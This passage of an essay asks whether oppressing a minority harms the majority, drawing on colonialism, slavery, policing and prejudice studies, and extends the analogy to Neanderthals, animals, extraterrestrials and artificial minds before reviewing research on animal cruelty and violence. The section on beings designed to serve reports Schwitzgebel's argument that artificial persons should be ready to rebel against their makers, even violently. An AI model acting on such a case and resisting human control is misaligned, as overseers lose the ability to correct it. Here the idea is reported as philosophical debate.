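The Martinican poet and politician Aimé Césaire made a similar claim about whole nations in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950). He argued that a colonizer who eases his conscience by seeing other people as animals gets used to treating them as animals, and becomes more like an animal himself. Césaire called this the "boomerang effect". He thought Europeans had tolerated the methods the Nazis later used when the victims were Algerian Arabs, Indian labourers or Africans, and were outraged at Hitler mainly because he used them on white people.

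Much of Césaire's evidence comes from the colonizers' own words. One French officer in Algeria wrote that he had heads cut off to banish troubling thoughts, and another man described bringing home a barrel of ears. That they recorded such things so freely supports the claim that colonial war had numbed them, but it doesn't show that colonial war led to Nazism. Britain and France had larger and older empires than Germany, which lost its colonies after the First World War, and neither came under a ruler like Hitler. Some Nazi methods also spread in the opposite direction, from Germany to occupied territory. German doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 disabled people in 1940 and 1941, most of them Germans, and many of the staff later ran death camps for Jews in Poland.

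Césaire also quotes two writers who held the opposite theory. The French philosopher Ernest Renan wanted to send the adventurers who disturbed European society to conquer other countries. In 1907 Carl Siger called the colonies a "safety valve", where people could indulge in violence that would cause trouble at home. Césaire quotes them to show how openly Europeans once defended conquest, but if Siger was right, colonial brutality made Europe more peaceful. Neither Siger nor Césaire compared crime or repression in countries with and without colonies, or followed the careers of men who came home.

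In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described how colonial officials in Africa and Asia learned to sort people by race and to rule by decree, without parliaments or courts to restrain them. She thought this gave Europeans a working example of a kind of government they later suffered themselves. But she also thought Britain had largely escaped this effect by keeping colonial methods out of domestic politics. On her account, the damage depends on whether a state can maintain that separation.

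France failed to keep colonial violence out of its domestic politics during the Algerian war of independence. In May 1958 a revolt by settlers and army officers in Algiers brought down the Fourth Republic, which shows that a colonial army can threaten the government that sent it. The Paris police chief, Maurice Papon, had been a prefect in Algeria. His officers killed dozens of Algerian demonstrators in October 1961, and some historians put the number far higher. The following February they charged a crowd near the Charonne metro station, and nine French trade unionists died. These killings look like colonial violence returning to France, but Papon's time in Algeria cannot fully explain his conduct, because he had already helped to deport Jews from Bordeaux during the Second World War.

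### Freedoms that white Americans lost

The link between oppression and lost freedom is easier to establish for American slavery, because those who restricted white citizens' freedom openly said they did so to protect slavery.

In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society posted large numbers of pamphlets to addresses in the South. A crowd in Charleston, South Carolina, broke into the post office, took the pamphlets and burned them. Postmaster General Amos Kendall conceded that he had no legal power to exclude such mail, but refused to make local postmasters deliver it. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary" publications from the Southern mails. Congress declined, and in 1836 made it an offence for postmasters to withhold mail unlawfully. Many Southern postmasters still withheld abolitionist papers, which restricted the mail of free white people, who were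 the senders and most of the intended readers.

In May 1836, the House of Representatives resolved to set aside all petitions about slavery without printing or discussing them. From 1840, it refused even to receive them. This "gag rule" limited petitioning, a right the First Amendment protects. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, campaigned against the rule until the House dropped it in December 1844.

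Other laws put white people at risk of prison. In 1854 a Virginia court jailed a white seamstress in Norfolk for a month for teaching free Black children to read. The federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 let officers call on bystanders to help catch runaways, and anyone who hid one faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. After slavery ended, Southern states introduced poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black men from voting, which also kept many poor white men from the polls.

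Northern congressmen and Southern postmasters did not have to become crueler people to suppress antislavery petitions and pamphlets. A state that holds millions of people by force has reason to fear pamphlets, petitions and teachers, and it can suppress them only by restricting the people who write, sign or teach. The restrictions were narrow, since white Southerners could still argue about tariffs or banks. They also caused a backlash among the many Northerners who cared little about slaves but a great deal about their own right to petition, and some of them joined the opposition to slavery as a result. The dispute over slavery eventually led to a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, most of them white. The war was by far the greatest harm that slavery brought on the white majority, though slaveholders might have avoided it by giving way.

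### Colonial tactics in domestic policing

In *Policing Empires*, Go (2023) examines whether Césaire's boomerang effect also occurred in Britain and the United States. He follows the police in both countries from the founding of London's force in 1829 to the 1980s, traces tactics such as tear gas and fingerprinting to the colonies where officials developed them, and identifies the veterans who brought them home. He relies on historical evidence from careers, documents and some arrest records. He first published part of the American case in the *American Journal of Sociology* (2020).

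August Vollmer, for example, fought Filipino guerrillas before he became police chief of Berkeley, California. In an extract on the history website Bunk, Go writes that leading citizens wanted Vollmer because they were worried about Chinese gangsters, and that his first campaigns included raids on Chinese gambling houses. In 1967 John Nelson, a Vietnam veteran, helped create the first American SWAT team, a heavily armed police unit in Los Angeles. Booth (2024) notes in a review of *Policing Empires* that the team's first significant action was a raid on the local headquarters of the Black Panther Party.

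Tracing careers and tactics can show where a method came from, but it can't easily show what the police would have become without an empire, because Britain and the United States both had one. Miller, in another review of *Policing Empires*, thinks that prejudice against immigrants explains the early New York police better than colonial precedent does. He also points out that London's police began during a struggle over the right to vote, when the government feared English workers as well as the Irish. Booth makes a similar objection about Manchester, where the Irish-born were only 12.5% of the population in 1841 and cotton manufacturers wanted police to control the whole working class. Higate (2025), also reviewing *Policing Empires*, complains that Go uses "militarization" as a catch-all. He cites an argument that policing has been warlike from the start, which would mean that the empire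 did not turn a peaceful police force into a warlike one.

Even if Go is right about where the tactics came from, the people who suffered from them at home were mostly other minorities. When the London police attacked a left-wing rally in Trafalgar Square in 1887, hundreds were injured and three people died. According to Go, public anger forced the police chief, Charles Warren, to resign. Warren, a veteran of imperial wars, had tried to make the force more military. But Londoners raised little objection to fingerprinting, which a former police inspector general in Bengal had introduced, because they expected the police to use it on groups they already distrusted. So mistreatment did spread to new victims, but the majority could protect itself from much of it.

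That protection was incomplete. From the 1960s, London's Special Patrol Group used tactics from colonial wars in Black neighbourhoods. In 1979 one of its officers almost certainly killed Blair Peach, a white teacher, at a demonstration against the far right. But not every imported method harmed the majority. Fingerprinting helps the police catch murderers and can clear innocent suspects, whatever the reason it was introduced.

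### How long prejudice lasts

Statistical studies can test claims about character without relying on witnesses. *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) compares white people in different counties of the American South. Those who live where slaves made up a large share of the population in 1860 are more likely today to be Republicans, to oppose affirmative action and to express resentment or coldness toward Black people. An early version drew on a sample of more than 39,000 white Southerners, according to Good Authority.

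These counties might differ for reasons unrelated to slavery. According to the early abstract on Marginal Revolution, the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the present Black population, urban-rural differences, and destruction in the Civil War. They also used the land's suitability for growing cotton, which made slavery more profitable but should not otherwise affect racial attitudes today. This makes it more plausible that slavery caused the difference, though cotton land could have shaped local politics in other ways after 1865.

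To explain the result, Acharya and colleagues argue that white Southerners had political and economic reasons to strengthen racist norms and institutions after emancipation, for instance to keep Black workers' wages low and stop them from voting. Parents and communities then passed the attitudes on. Jefferson would have recognized children learning contempt from their parents, but Acharya and colleagues trace that contempt to the majority's interests after slavery ended rather than to the habit of owning slaves.

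In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth find that local antisemitism persisted over a much longer period. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348–50, people in many towns blamed the Jews and murdered them, while people in other towns with Jewish communities did not. In the 1920s, the towns with medieval massacres were about six times as likely as the others to see attacks on Jews. They also gave the Nazi Party more votes in 1928, deported more of their Jews after 1933 and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The persistence was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

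Voigtländer and Voth treat the massacres as a sign of how antisemitic a town already was, so their results do not show that killing Jews made people more antisemitic. Their results also do not show that hatred of one group turns into hatred of others. They checked whether the towns with massacres were more violent or politically extreme in general, and concluded that this did not explain their results. Slavery's legacy also mainly concerns attitudes toward the group that was enslaved. In a later account of their work, Acharya and colleagues report that the share of the population enslaved in 1860 is linked to white political attitudes "especially on issues related to race".

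Both studies therefore suggest that prejudice can last for generations and remain directed mainly at the same group. Such prejudice can still harm the majority. Germans who voted for the Nazis helped bring about a dictatorship that abolished their own freedoms and a war that killed millions of Germans. But many voted for the party for other reasons, including unemployment, and nobody has shown that Hitler would have failed to take power without the medieval massacres.

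### Liberty for insiders

Free institutions have often existed alongside brutality to outsiders. Athenian citizens voted, sat on juries and debated in the assembly for most of two centuries while owning large numbers of slaves. The statesman Edmund Burke told Parliament in 1775 that slaveholders in the southern American colonies were especially attached to liberty because they saw it as a mark of rank. In *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975), the historian Edmund Morgan argued that slavery helped rich Virginians accept equality among white men, because so many of the poorest workers were slaves and therefore excluded from it.

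So oppression does not always destroy the oppressors' own freedom, and how much they lose seems to depend on how much opposition they have to suppress. Southern states tightened their laws after Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831 and Northern abolitionists began sending pamphlets. White South Africans had competitive elections and fairly independent courts when apartheid began in 1948. As resistance grew, the government banned white critics from speaking in public and, from 1963, let the police hold anyone for 90 days without trial. These are only a few cases, and both governments had other reasons to restrict their opponents, but the pattern fits what the American censors openly aimed to do.

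A state that seized copper from a valley where Neanderthals still lived might leave human freedoms alone for generations if the Neanderthals were few and had no human allies. If journalists and lawyers defended them, the government would have to tolerate the criticism or start censoring humans.

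## How far another species resembles a human minority

German firms lost money by expelling Jewish managers, and white Southerners lost some of their own freedom by keeping slaves. In both cases the victims were human. To expect similar harm from mistreating another species is to argue by analogy:

1. Where mistreating a minority harmed the majority, it did so because of certain features of the minority and its position.
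2. Another species would share those features.
3. Mistreating that species would therefore do similar harm.

Five features seem to have mattered. Some minorities had skills the majority needed, and some could resist. The institutions that majorities built to hold minorities down also worked against people in the majority. The line between the groups was often disputed, so the majority had to police its own members. Some families also crossed that line.

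A species could share only one of the five features, and each feature supports only the harm it caused. If a species has rare skills but cannot fight, humans who mistreat it can expect to lose trade but need not expect a revolt. The second premise therefore requires checking each feature separately, and the answer differs for the Neanderthals in the valley, for intelligent animals such as chimpanzees and elephants, for extraterrestrials and for artificial minds.

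### Skills

Majorities that mistreated a minority lost most when they could not replace what its members knew. Neanderthals who understood the valley's plants would be in a strong position, but only until a botanist had catalogued them. Animals are in a weaker position. As Koop-Monteiro (2021) notes in *Including animals in sociology*, horses once carried people and oxen pulled ploughs, but machines now do more work than either. Farm handlers still try to win animals' trust, because trusting animals are easier to move and slaughter. This gives handlers a selfish reason to be gentle, but no reason to spare the animals' lives.

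Extraterrestrials who had crossed space would know a great deal that humans do not, but creatures that a human probe found under the ice of a distant moon might know nothing useful to humans.

Artificial minds may be both the most useful and the easiest to replace. Bryson (2010) recommends in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that makers continuously back up a robot's brain and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a human or a robot from a fire. German firms could not copy their Jewish managers before dismissing them, whereas an owner who can restore a robot from yesterday's backup loses at most a day's work by ruining it.

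### Resistance

Two thousand Neanderthals could ambush a convoy but not defeat an army. Animals attack, escape and disobey, but they cannot plan an uprising or ally with a hostile state. Koop-Monteiro relays a warning that researchers who study only confined animals may underestimate what animals can do, and should also study sanctuaries. Aliens able to reach Earth could probably defeat humans. How well artificial minds could resist depends on how their makers build them and what they connect them to.

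Animals also harm humans without resisting. Factory farms pollute nearby communities, and diseases pass from animals to people. These harms resemble the virus in the Neanderthal camps more than anything in the history of minorities.

### Institutions

Informers and prison camps can be used against anyone, and guards who had learned to hold Neanderthals could hold humans without retraining, whereas a cattle chute would not help suppress a trade union. Even so, the use of animals can restrict human freedom. In 2014, after activists released a video of workers beating dairy cows, Idaho made it a crime to film farm operations without the owner's consent. The filming ban resembled the Southern censorship of abolitionist mail, on a much smaller scale, and federal courts struck it down as a violation of free speech.

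In *Animal Oppression and Human Violence*, as Koop-Monteiro summarizes it, the sociologist David Nibert makes the far bigger claim that herds created wealth which owners needed warriors to defend, and that horses and cattle allowed armies to fight longer wars. The Americas had neither animal before colonization, and wars there may have been shorter, but the two hemispheres differed in many other ways. A well-treated horse would also have carried a soldier just as far, so the harm came from using animals, whether or not anyone was cruel to them.

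A state that wanted to control artificial minds might have to stop sympathetic people from hiding or copying them, which would mean searching humans' computers. Controlling a few stranded extraterrestrials would require guards and secrecy, but probably not a system of laws.

### Who counts as human

A law that takes rights away from one group also endangers people who look like members of that group. Under apartheid, South Africa classified its residents by race. In 1966 officials classified Sandra Laing, a ten-year-old with two white parents, as "Coloured" because of her appearance, and she had to leave her white school.

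A law against Neanderthals would also put some humans at risk of being classified as Neanderthals. Most people outside Africa already have some Neanderthal DNA, so legislators would have to decide how much made someone a Neanderthal, and courts would have to classify the children of mixed couples. The risk is lower with pigs or extraterrestrials, because nobody is likely to mistake a human for either.

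People disagree about which machines have minds. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Few researchers agreed, but *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues that it is unclear exactly what LaMDA lacked. If a future machine pleads not to be deleted, and some mainstream theories imply that it is conscious, reasonable people will want to respect the plea. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza describe how a mistake could do harm. Rescuers might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing, or they might save the humans and abandon six robots that matter as much as humans do. Such a dispute could divide humans bitterly, but it would not put anyone in Sandra Laing's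 position, because people rarely lose rights by being mistaken for machines.

### Families

In 1959 a Virginia court gave Richard Loving, a white man, a suspended prison sentence for marrying a woman who was not white. Family ties expose members of the majority to laws aimed at a minority, but they also give the minority defenders. The Lovings later won the Supreme Court case that ended laws against interracial marriage.

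Humans and Neanderthals have had children together before and might do so again. Humans feel affection for animals but have no kinship with them, and affection is a weak protection. Koop-Monteiro describes ranchers who feel like fathers or mothers to animals they later sell. People also become attached to machines very easily. In the 1990s Bryson worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, and colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be wrong to unplug it. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that humans would probably owe extra duties to artificial minds because humans had made them, and Schwitzgebel has since compared these duties to a parent's. But owing these duties would not make humans kin to such minds, and a company could make millions of them without caring about any.

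| Feature | Human-like species | Intelligent animals | Extraterrestrials | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills humans need | Perhaps a few rare ones | Mostly replaceable | Many, if they came here | Many, but easy to copy |
| Ability to resist | Yes, if numerous | Only as individuals or herds | Great, if they came here | Depends on design |
| Institutions usable on humans | Yes | Few | Unclear | Some, such as searches of computers |
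| Disputed boundary | Yes | Hardly | Unlikely | Yes, over which have minds |
| Family ties | Possible | Affection only | Unlikely | Attachment only |

The analogy is therefore strongest for a human-like species, though two thousand individuals might be too few for some of the features to matter much. It is weak for animals. For artificial minds, its strength depends largely on how their makers design them, and a maker might leave out any wish to be free.

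### Beings designed to serve

Much of the harm that slavery did to free people came from the effort to control slaves who wanted to escape. The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), argues that it might be acceptable to create beings who enjoy serving, even if they are persons with the same moral standing as humans. He uses "person" in the philosophical sense, in which the film character E.T. is a person but not a human.

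Petersen imagines a machine that can make any kind of person. Using it to make someone much like an ordinary human, or someone with an unusual love of mathematics, seems no worse than having a child. Evolution might one day produce an identical person, and if that person would be free, so is the one the machine makes. By the same reasoning, he argues, it is acceptable to make a person who loves helping others, and then one who loves doing laundry. The person who loves laundry has their own reason to want it clean, so their owner is not using them merely as a means. Nobody has deprived them of a better life either, because a person designed to love sculpture would have been somebody else. Petersen admits that he still sometimes feels something about this is "ethically fishy."

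If the argument fails, it probably fails in the step from the mathematician to the launderer. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler with a fully human range of abilities who would gladly die to prevent a 1% chance of his owner's death. Jeeves matters as much as his owner, but his makers designed him not to see this. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any artificial mind with human moral standing should have self-respect and time to explore other values.

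In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons* (2025), Schwitzgebel compares willing AI servants with Cam, who has cleaned up in his university's cafeteria since the 1980s. Cam likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot that chose a similar life would have self-respect and would quit if conditions became bad enough. Schwitzgebel thinks artificial persons should be ready to rebel against serious oppression, even violently, unless creating an obedient one were the only way to save humanity. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), Bales argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) also concludes that making obedient servants with human-level intelligence is unethical, though it concedes that there could be exceptions.

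Bryson would avoid the problem by never making artificial persons. Her paper is titled "Robots Should Be Slaves", but she means that robots should be "servants you own", and she thinks their builders have a duty to make only robots to which nobody owes anything. If builders succeed, there is no second sapient species and the analogy with a human minority doesn't apply, but it is hard to know whether they have succeeded.

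If Petersen's launderers existed and their design worked, they would not revolt or withhold their labour, so humans would lose nothing in those ways. But the design might not work forever. Petersen thinks a person must be able to reconsider its desires, though he suggests a launderer might be as unlikely to give up laundry as a human is to give up food or sex. If one launderer in 10,000 did so each year, a population of ten million would produce 1,000 unwilling servants a year. Petersen says it would be wrong to make them continue. Owners who did so anyway would be keeping slaves with the same reasons to resist as any others.

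Having servants could damage the masters' character even if the servants are happy. Petersen considers the objection that people used to willing servants would become callous toward those who do not want to serve. He replies that people don't assume everyone likes haggis just because some do, and that education could teach children to distinguish those who want to serve from those who don't. This may be too optimistic. A child whose household servants never refuse might learn that other people have different wishes, but would get little practice in giving way to them.

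Obedient minds could also be dangerous because their owners could order them to do harm. Governments have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and a ruler whose soldiers could not refuse would be safer from his own people. Treating the soldiers kindly would not remove this danger, because it comes from their obedience. But giving them the freedom to refuse also has drawbacks. Schwitzgebel and Garza acknowledge that artificial minds free to choose their own values could be less useful and more dangerous to humans, so ethics and self-interest might conflict.

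### Objections to the comparison

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970, and Peter Singer popularized Ryder's comparison with racism. The comparison concerns whether mistreatment is wrong, not whether it harms the majority. A planter who grew rich from slavery, for example, wronged his slaves as much as one who went bankrupt.

Hopster describes Singer's method as consistency reasoning, in which like cases deserve like treatment unless they differ in a morally relevant way. Kagan's intuition about human pain would supply such a difference, and he adds that racists, by contrast, rely on false factual claims. Hopster answers that a racist could also appeal to intuition and claim that it matters whether the pain is a white man's.

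The philosopher Carl Cohen accepted the label "speciesist" in a 1986 article defending animal experiments. He argued that there are no morally relevant differences between races, whereas animals have no rights because they cannot make moral claims or understand duties. That reason would not apply to Neanderthals if they could accuse humans of breaking a promise and understand why promises bind.

Other critics worry that the comparison harms people. In *The Dreaded Comparison* (1988), Marjorie Spiegel set the branding, chaining and transport of slaves beside the treatment of animals. She thought this could offend only those who already looked down on animals, but racists have long called Black people animals to justify abusing them, and someone who remembers this can object to the comparison without despising any animal. The political scientist Claire Jean Kim has criticized animal activists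 for using slavery as an analogy as if racism against Black people were over. In *Dangerous Crossings* (2015) she examines, among other disputes, a campaign against live-animal markets in San Francisco's Chinatown. Campaigners called the markets cruel, and Chinese American defenders called the campaign racist. Kim wants each side to take the other's complaint seriously.

In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Birhane and van Dijk make a similar objection about machines, arguing that listing slaves, women and robots together dehumanizes the people without humanizing the robots. They criticize the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh for writing that "we have emancipated slaves, women, and some animals", because it makes freedom sound like a gift from white men. They also regard robot rights as a distraction from biased software, exploited workers and lost privacy. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*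 (2021) recounts a similar complaint from Pakistani colleagues of Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote an early essay on robot rights. They mocked him for worrying about robots when they had no human rights themselves.

Defenders of the comparison reply that it exposes a dangerous habit of excluding others. The philosopher David Gunkel points out that people in power have repeatedly defined others as less than human, and he sees the same exclusion in the refusal even to discuss robots. Birhane and van Dijk answer that treating people as less than human has meant using them as instruments, and that robots are instruments. With the lawyer Frank Pasquale, they argued at the 2021 We Robot conference that robot rights would most resemble corporate rights, which they consider harmful. Salib and Goldstein, however, cite corporate rights as an encouraging precedent.

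These arguments don't support denying rights to Neanderthals. Birhane and van Dijk object to robot rights because they think robots are not the kind of being that can have or lack rights, and they say that animals are. The complaint about distraction could apply to any species, but it depends on whether concern for one group reduces concern for another, which researchers can test.

### What animals and machines can test

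Studies of how people treat animals and most present machines can test only the third route of harm, in which mistreatment changes the people responsible. If cruelty to animals makes people crueler to humans, those who begin hurting or killing animals should become more violent toward humans than similar people who do not. If contempt for one group increases contempt for others, the two should occur in the same people, and reducing one should reduce the other. Petersen's example of the haggis suggests instead that people will treat the cases separately, so that being rude to a machine will not make someone ruder to his colleagues.

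Birhane and van Dijk give a reason to think that mistreating a machine would have a greater effect on people who believe it might suffer than on people who are sure it cannot. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, volunteers thought they were giving painful electric shocks to a man who was really an actor, and one later searched the death notices for fear of having killed him. Birhane and van Dijk argue that people who think of their robots as slaves turn themselves into slave owners in a similar sense, and that the only possible victims are those people and perhaps their society.

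Bryson expects kindness to machines, rather than cruelty, to leave people worse off. She thinks people have limited time and attention for social life, so giving more to machines may leave less for other people. An experiment to test this would have to measure what volunteers do for other people afterwards, as well as how they feel about the machine.

Finding no effect would be only weak evidence about Neanderthals, who share far more of the five features with human minorities. A clear effect would be stronger evidence if researchers could rule out other causes, such as the sight of blood or the low pay of slaughterhouse work.

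## Whether cruelty to animals leads to violence against people

Several philosophers have condemned cruelty to animals mainly for what it does to humans. Thomas Aquinas thought God had given animals to people for their use, so he had to explain why the Bible forbids taking a mother bird together with her young. One explanation he gave in the *Summa contra Gentiles* was that someone who is cruel to animals may go on to be cruel to humans. The idea is much older than Aquinas, although *Understanding the Link between Animal Cruelty and Family Violence* (Jegatheesan, Enders-Slegers and colleagues, 2020) dates its first record to the thirteenth century, when he wrote. In the *Metamorphoses*, the Roman poet Ovid has Pythagoras warn that a man who cuts a calf's throat is preparing himself to shed human blood.

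John Locke applied the idea to education in 1693. He had seen children torment young birds and butterflies, and he thought the habit would "harden their minds even towards men". He approved of a mother who let her daughters keep dogs, squirrels and birds as long as they looked after the animals well.

### Kant's argument

Immanuel Kant gave the idea its best-known form in his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive in his students' notes. He imagines a dog that has served its master faithfully and grown too old to work. If the master shoots it, Kant says, he does not wrong the dog, but he damages the kindness in himself that he ought to show to people. Kant called the duty to spare the dog an indirect duty, meaning that it concerns the dog but is owed to humanity. The reasoning has five steps:

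1. Animals show pain and loyalty much as humans do, and people respond to both with the same feelings.
2. Someone who is cruel to animals has to suppress those feelings, which then grow weaker.
3. People whose sympathy has weakened treat other people worse.
4. People have a duty to treat one another well, and therefore to look after their own sympathy.
5. So they have a duty not to be cruel to animals, although they do not owe it to the animals.

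The first three steps of Kant's argument are claims about psychology. A selfish person could accept them and replace the fourth with a wish not to live among callous neighbours. The argument would then give a self-interested reason for restraint.

Kant allowed painful experiments on animals because he thought their purpose was praiseworthy, and condemned cruelty for sport. But if the harm comes from suppressing sympathy, a good purpose may not protect the experimenter from it. Kant seems to have partly accepted this, since he told his students that the English kept butchers and surgeons off juries, believing that familiarity with death had hardened them.

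Kant also thought people had duties to rational beings of any species. If he was right, humans would owe Neanderthals justice directly, and this argument would be unnecessary. The psychological link between cruelty to Neanderthals and violence against people would still matter for humans who rejected that duty. It is more plausible for Neanderthals than for dogs, because a Neanderthal's face and voice would be harder to ignore.

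### Nozick's objection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why harming animals should corrupt anyone if it is not wrong in itself. A person who enjoys hitting a baseball does not become more likely to hit someone's head, because he knows that people are not baseballs. If he sees an equally clear line between people and animals, harming animals should not make him more likely to harm people either. Nozick also asked whether butchers commit more murders than other people who have knives around.

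A Kantian can reply that a dog, unlike a baseball, howls when it is hit. Audiences cry over characters they know are fictional, so knowing that a being does not count morally may not stop people from responding emotionally to its suffering. A man who beats his dog has to ignore the howling, whatever he believes about the moral status of dogs, and this may get easier each time. Accepting Nozick's clear line between animals and people would keep him from concluding that he may beat people, but it might not restore the sympathy that used to hold him back.

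This reply explains how cruelty could spread from animals to people, but not how often it does. Surgeons also learn to cut into living bodies without flinching, and few people worry that they will be cold to their own children. They may have learned to set aside a feeling during surgery without losing it elsewhere. Nozick accepted that the question was empirical, and psychologists and criminologists have tried to answer it by studying people who hurt animals.

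### Graduation or general misconduct

To illustrate his point, Kant referred to William Hogarth's engravings *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (1751). The main character, Tom Nero, tortures a dog as a boy, beats a horse as a coachman, murders his lover and ends on the gallows. Criminologists call the modern version of this story the graduation hypothesis. It predicts that cruelty to animals comes before violence against people, and that it leads to violence in particular rather than to crime in general. In guidance for American police, the Justice Department's COPS Office describes cruelty to animals as often a precursor to violence against people.

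The rival explanation, the deviance generalization hypothesis, is that people who break one rule tend to break others. Gullone (2011), in *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework*, treats hurting animals as one kind of antisocial behaviour, alongside lying, stealing and fighting. She thinks it would be surprising if someone did only one of these things. On this view, cruelty to animals should be as closely associated with theft as with assault, and it could come before, after or at the same time as either.

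In 1999 the sociologist Arnold Arluke and three colleagues tested both predictions. They compared the criminal records of 153 people whom the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (MSPCA) had prosecuted between 1975 and 1996 with those of 153 neighbours who had no record of abusing animals. According to the MSPCA's *About the Link*, 70% of the abusers had also committed other crimes. They were five times as likely as their neighbours to have a record of violence, but also four times as likely to have one for property crime and three times as likely for drunken or disorderly behaviour. Animal abuse was no more likely to come before a violent offence than after it.

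The difference between five times and four times may be chance in groups of this size, so the pattern fits general misconduct better than graduation. But the evidence about which came first is weaker than it looks, because police and animal charities discover only some of what people do to animals. A man convicted of assault at 20 and of beating a dog at 30 may have tortured cats at eight. The MSPCA says the result shows that abusers are "more likely to commit" violence, which sounds like a forecast, but Arluke and his colleagues compared whole criminal records, in which much of the violence came before the animal abuse.

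The psychologist Glenn Walters tested the second prediction in 2013 by pooling earlier studies. In 14 of them, violent prisoners and patients were more likely than non-violent ones to have been cruel to animals. This seems to support graduation, but violent prisoners may differ from non-violent ones in other ways, such as having committed more crimes of every kind. Walters then pooled five other studies that measured both violent and non-violent offending. In samples of men, and of men and women together, cruelty to animals was linked as closely to non-violent crime as to violent crime. The five studies are few and their results varied widely, but they are evidence against a special connection with violence, at least among men.

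Faunalytics' *Animal Crime Demographics* summarizes a study of animal crimes in Chicago with similar results. Offenders who faced other charges at the same time mostly faced drug or other non-violent charges. Even the Animal Legal Defense Fund, a campaigning organization, says that people who abuse animals do not always go on to hurt humans, and that most research treats cruelty as one of several antisocial behaviours.

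### Why prison studies mislead

Much of the support for the idea that people graduate from hurting animals to hurting people comes from asking prisoners about their childhoods. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera's *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence* reviewed 32 studies from 1995 to 2017, 18 of which used prison inmates. Inmates who remembered hurting animals repeatedly as children were more likely to have been violent repeatedly as adults. But there is less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because six of them drew on the same 180 men and another four on the same 261. Prisoners may also forget what they did, hide it or boast about it.

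Interviews with prisoners, even honest ones, can only show how many violent people were once cruel to animals. Predicting violence requires knowing how many people who were cruel to animals later became violent, and the two figures can be very different. Hurting an animal at least once is fairly common. Patterson-Kane (2017), in *The Link*, puts the rate in ordinary samples at roughly 30%. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 men have done it, that 20 of the 1,000 commit a serious violent crime, and that 12 of those 20 had hurt an animal. Then 60% of the violent men had been cruel to animals, but only 12 of the 300 who had hurt an animal, or 4%, became violent, compared with about 1% of the rest. In this example, men who had hurt an animal are more than three times as likely to become violent, but predicting violence from all of them would be wrong 96% of the time.

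Patterson-Kane and Piper (2009), in *Animal Abuse as a Sentinel for Human Violence*, concluded that violent offenders were more likely than others to report past cruelty to animals, but that most reported none. They also found little research to support the usual causal explanations, such as damaged empathy, and worried that courts and social workers had begun to rely on the link.

Reported rates of animal cruelty depend heavily on what researchers ask. *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen, 2024) reports that 1.8% of American adults in one national survey, 7.3% of French adolescents and 12% of Swiss adolescents admitted deliberate cruelty. A survey of American college students found that 55% had intentionally harmed or killed at least one animal. People who admit cruelty might be unusual when they are 1.8% of those surveyed, but they cannot be very unusual when they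 are more than half.

### Which came first

Adults remember childhood badly, so it is better to record what children do and then follow them. Gullone cites an analysis of children's behaviour problems in which the median age for a first act of cruelty to an animal was six and a half, compared with six for fighting, seven for bullying and seven and a half for assault. These are medians across many children, so they do not show the order in which any one child began these behaviours. Still, they do not look like a progression from animals to people, because fighting typically began before cruelty to animals.

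van Wijk, Hardeman and Endenburg (2018), in *Animal abuse*, found a similar order among 97 Dutch offenders. The police had first recorded them for some offence at an average age of 24, but for animal abuse at 34. About half had no other offence on record. These men and women had often acted on impulse out of frustration, and many were in debt. The Dutch team had no comparison group, and the ages are when the police caught people rather than when they first did anything, but Tom Nero's career does not seem typical.

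Prospective studies, which follow people forward in time, give the graduation hypothesis its best support. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera describe several in which cruelty to animals predicted later crime. One followed 363 American children, some of them from shelters for battered women, into their late teens or early twenties, and the link held after the researchers allowed for family income and the mother's education. In another, Walters followed more than 1,300 young American offenders. Those who had hurt animals went on to commit more violent crimes, even after he allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and early behaviour problems. But they also committed more crimes for money, which the graduation hypothesis does not predict.

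Walters and a colleague then looked at the same young offenders again and measured their temperament. Boys and girls who were unusually fearless and bad at restraining themselves were more likely to hurt animals and more likely to offend later. Once the analysis included these traits, cruelty to animals no longer had a clear effect of its own on later violence. A fearless, impulsive child might kick a dog at eight and a classmate at fifteen without the first act having led to the second.

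Violent homes could produce the same pattern. In a comparison that Gullone describes, 75% of aggressive criminals reported repeated and excessive abuse as children, against 31% of other criminals and 10% of non-criminals. Poverty may also contribute. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* (Reese, Vertalka and Richard, 2020) examined 302 police reports of animal cruelty in Detroit and found more in areas with high unemployment and high rents relative to income. Facts about the suspects did little to explain the differences between areas. However, the city has only 29 postal districts, a small number for testing so many possible causes.

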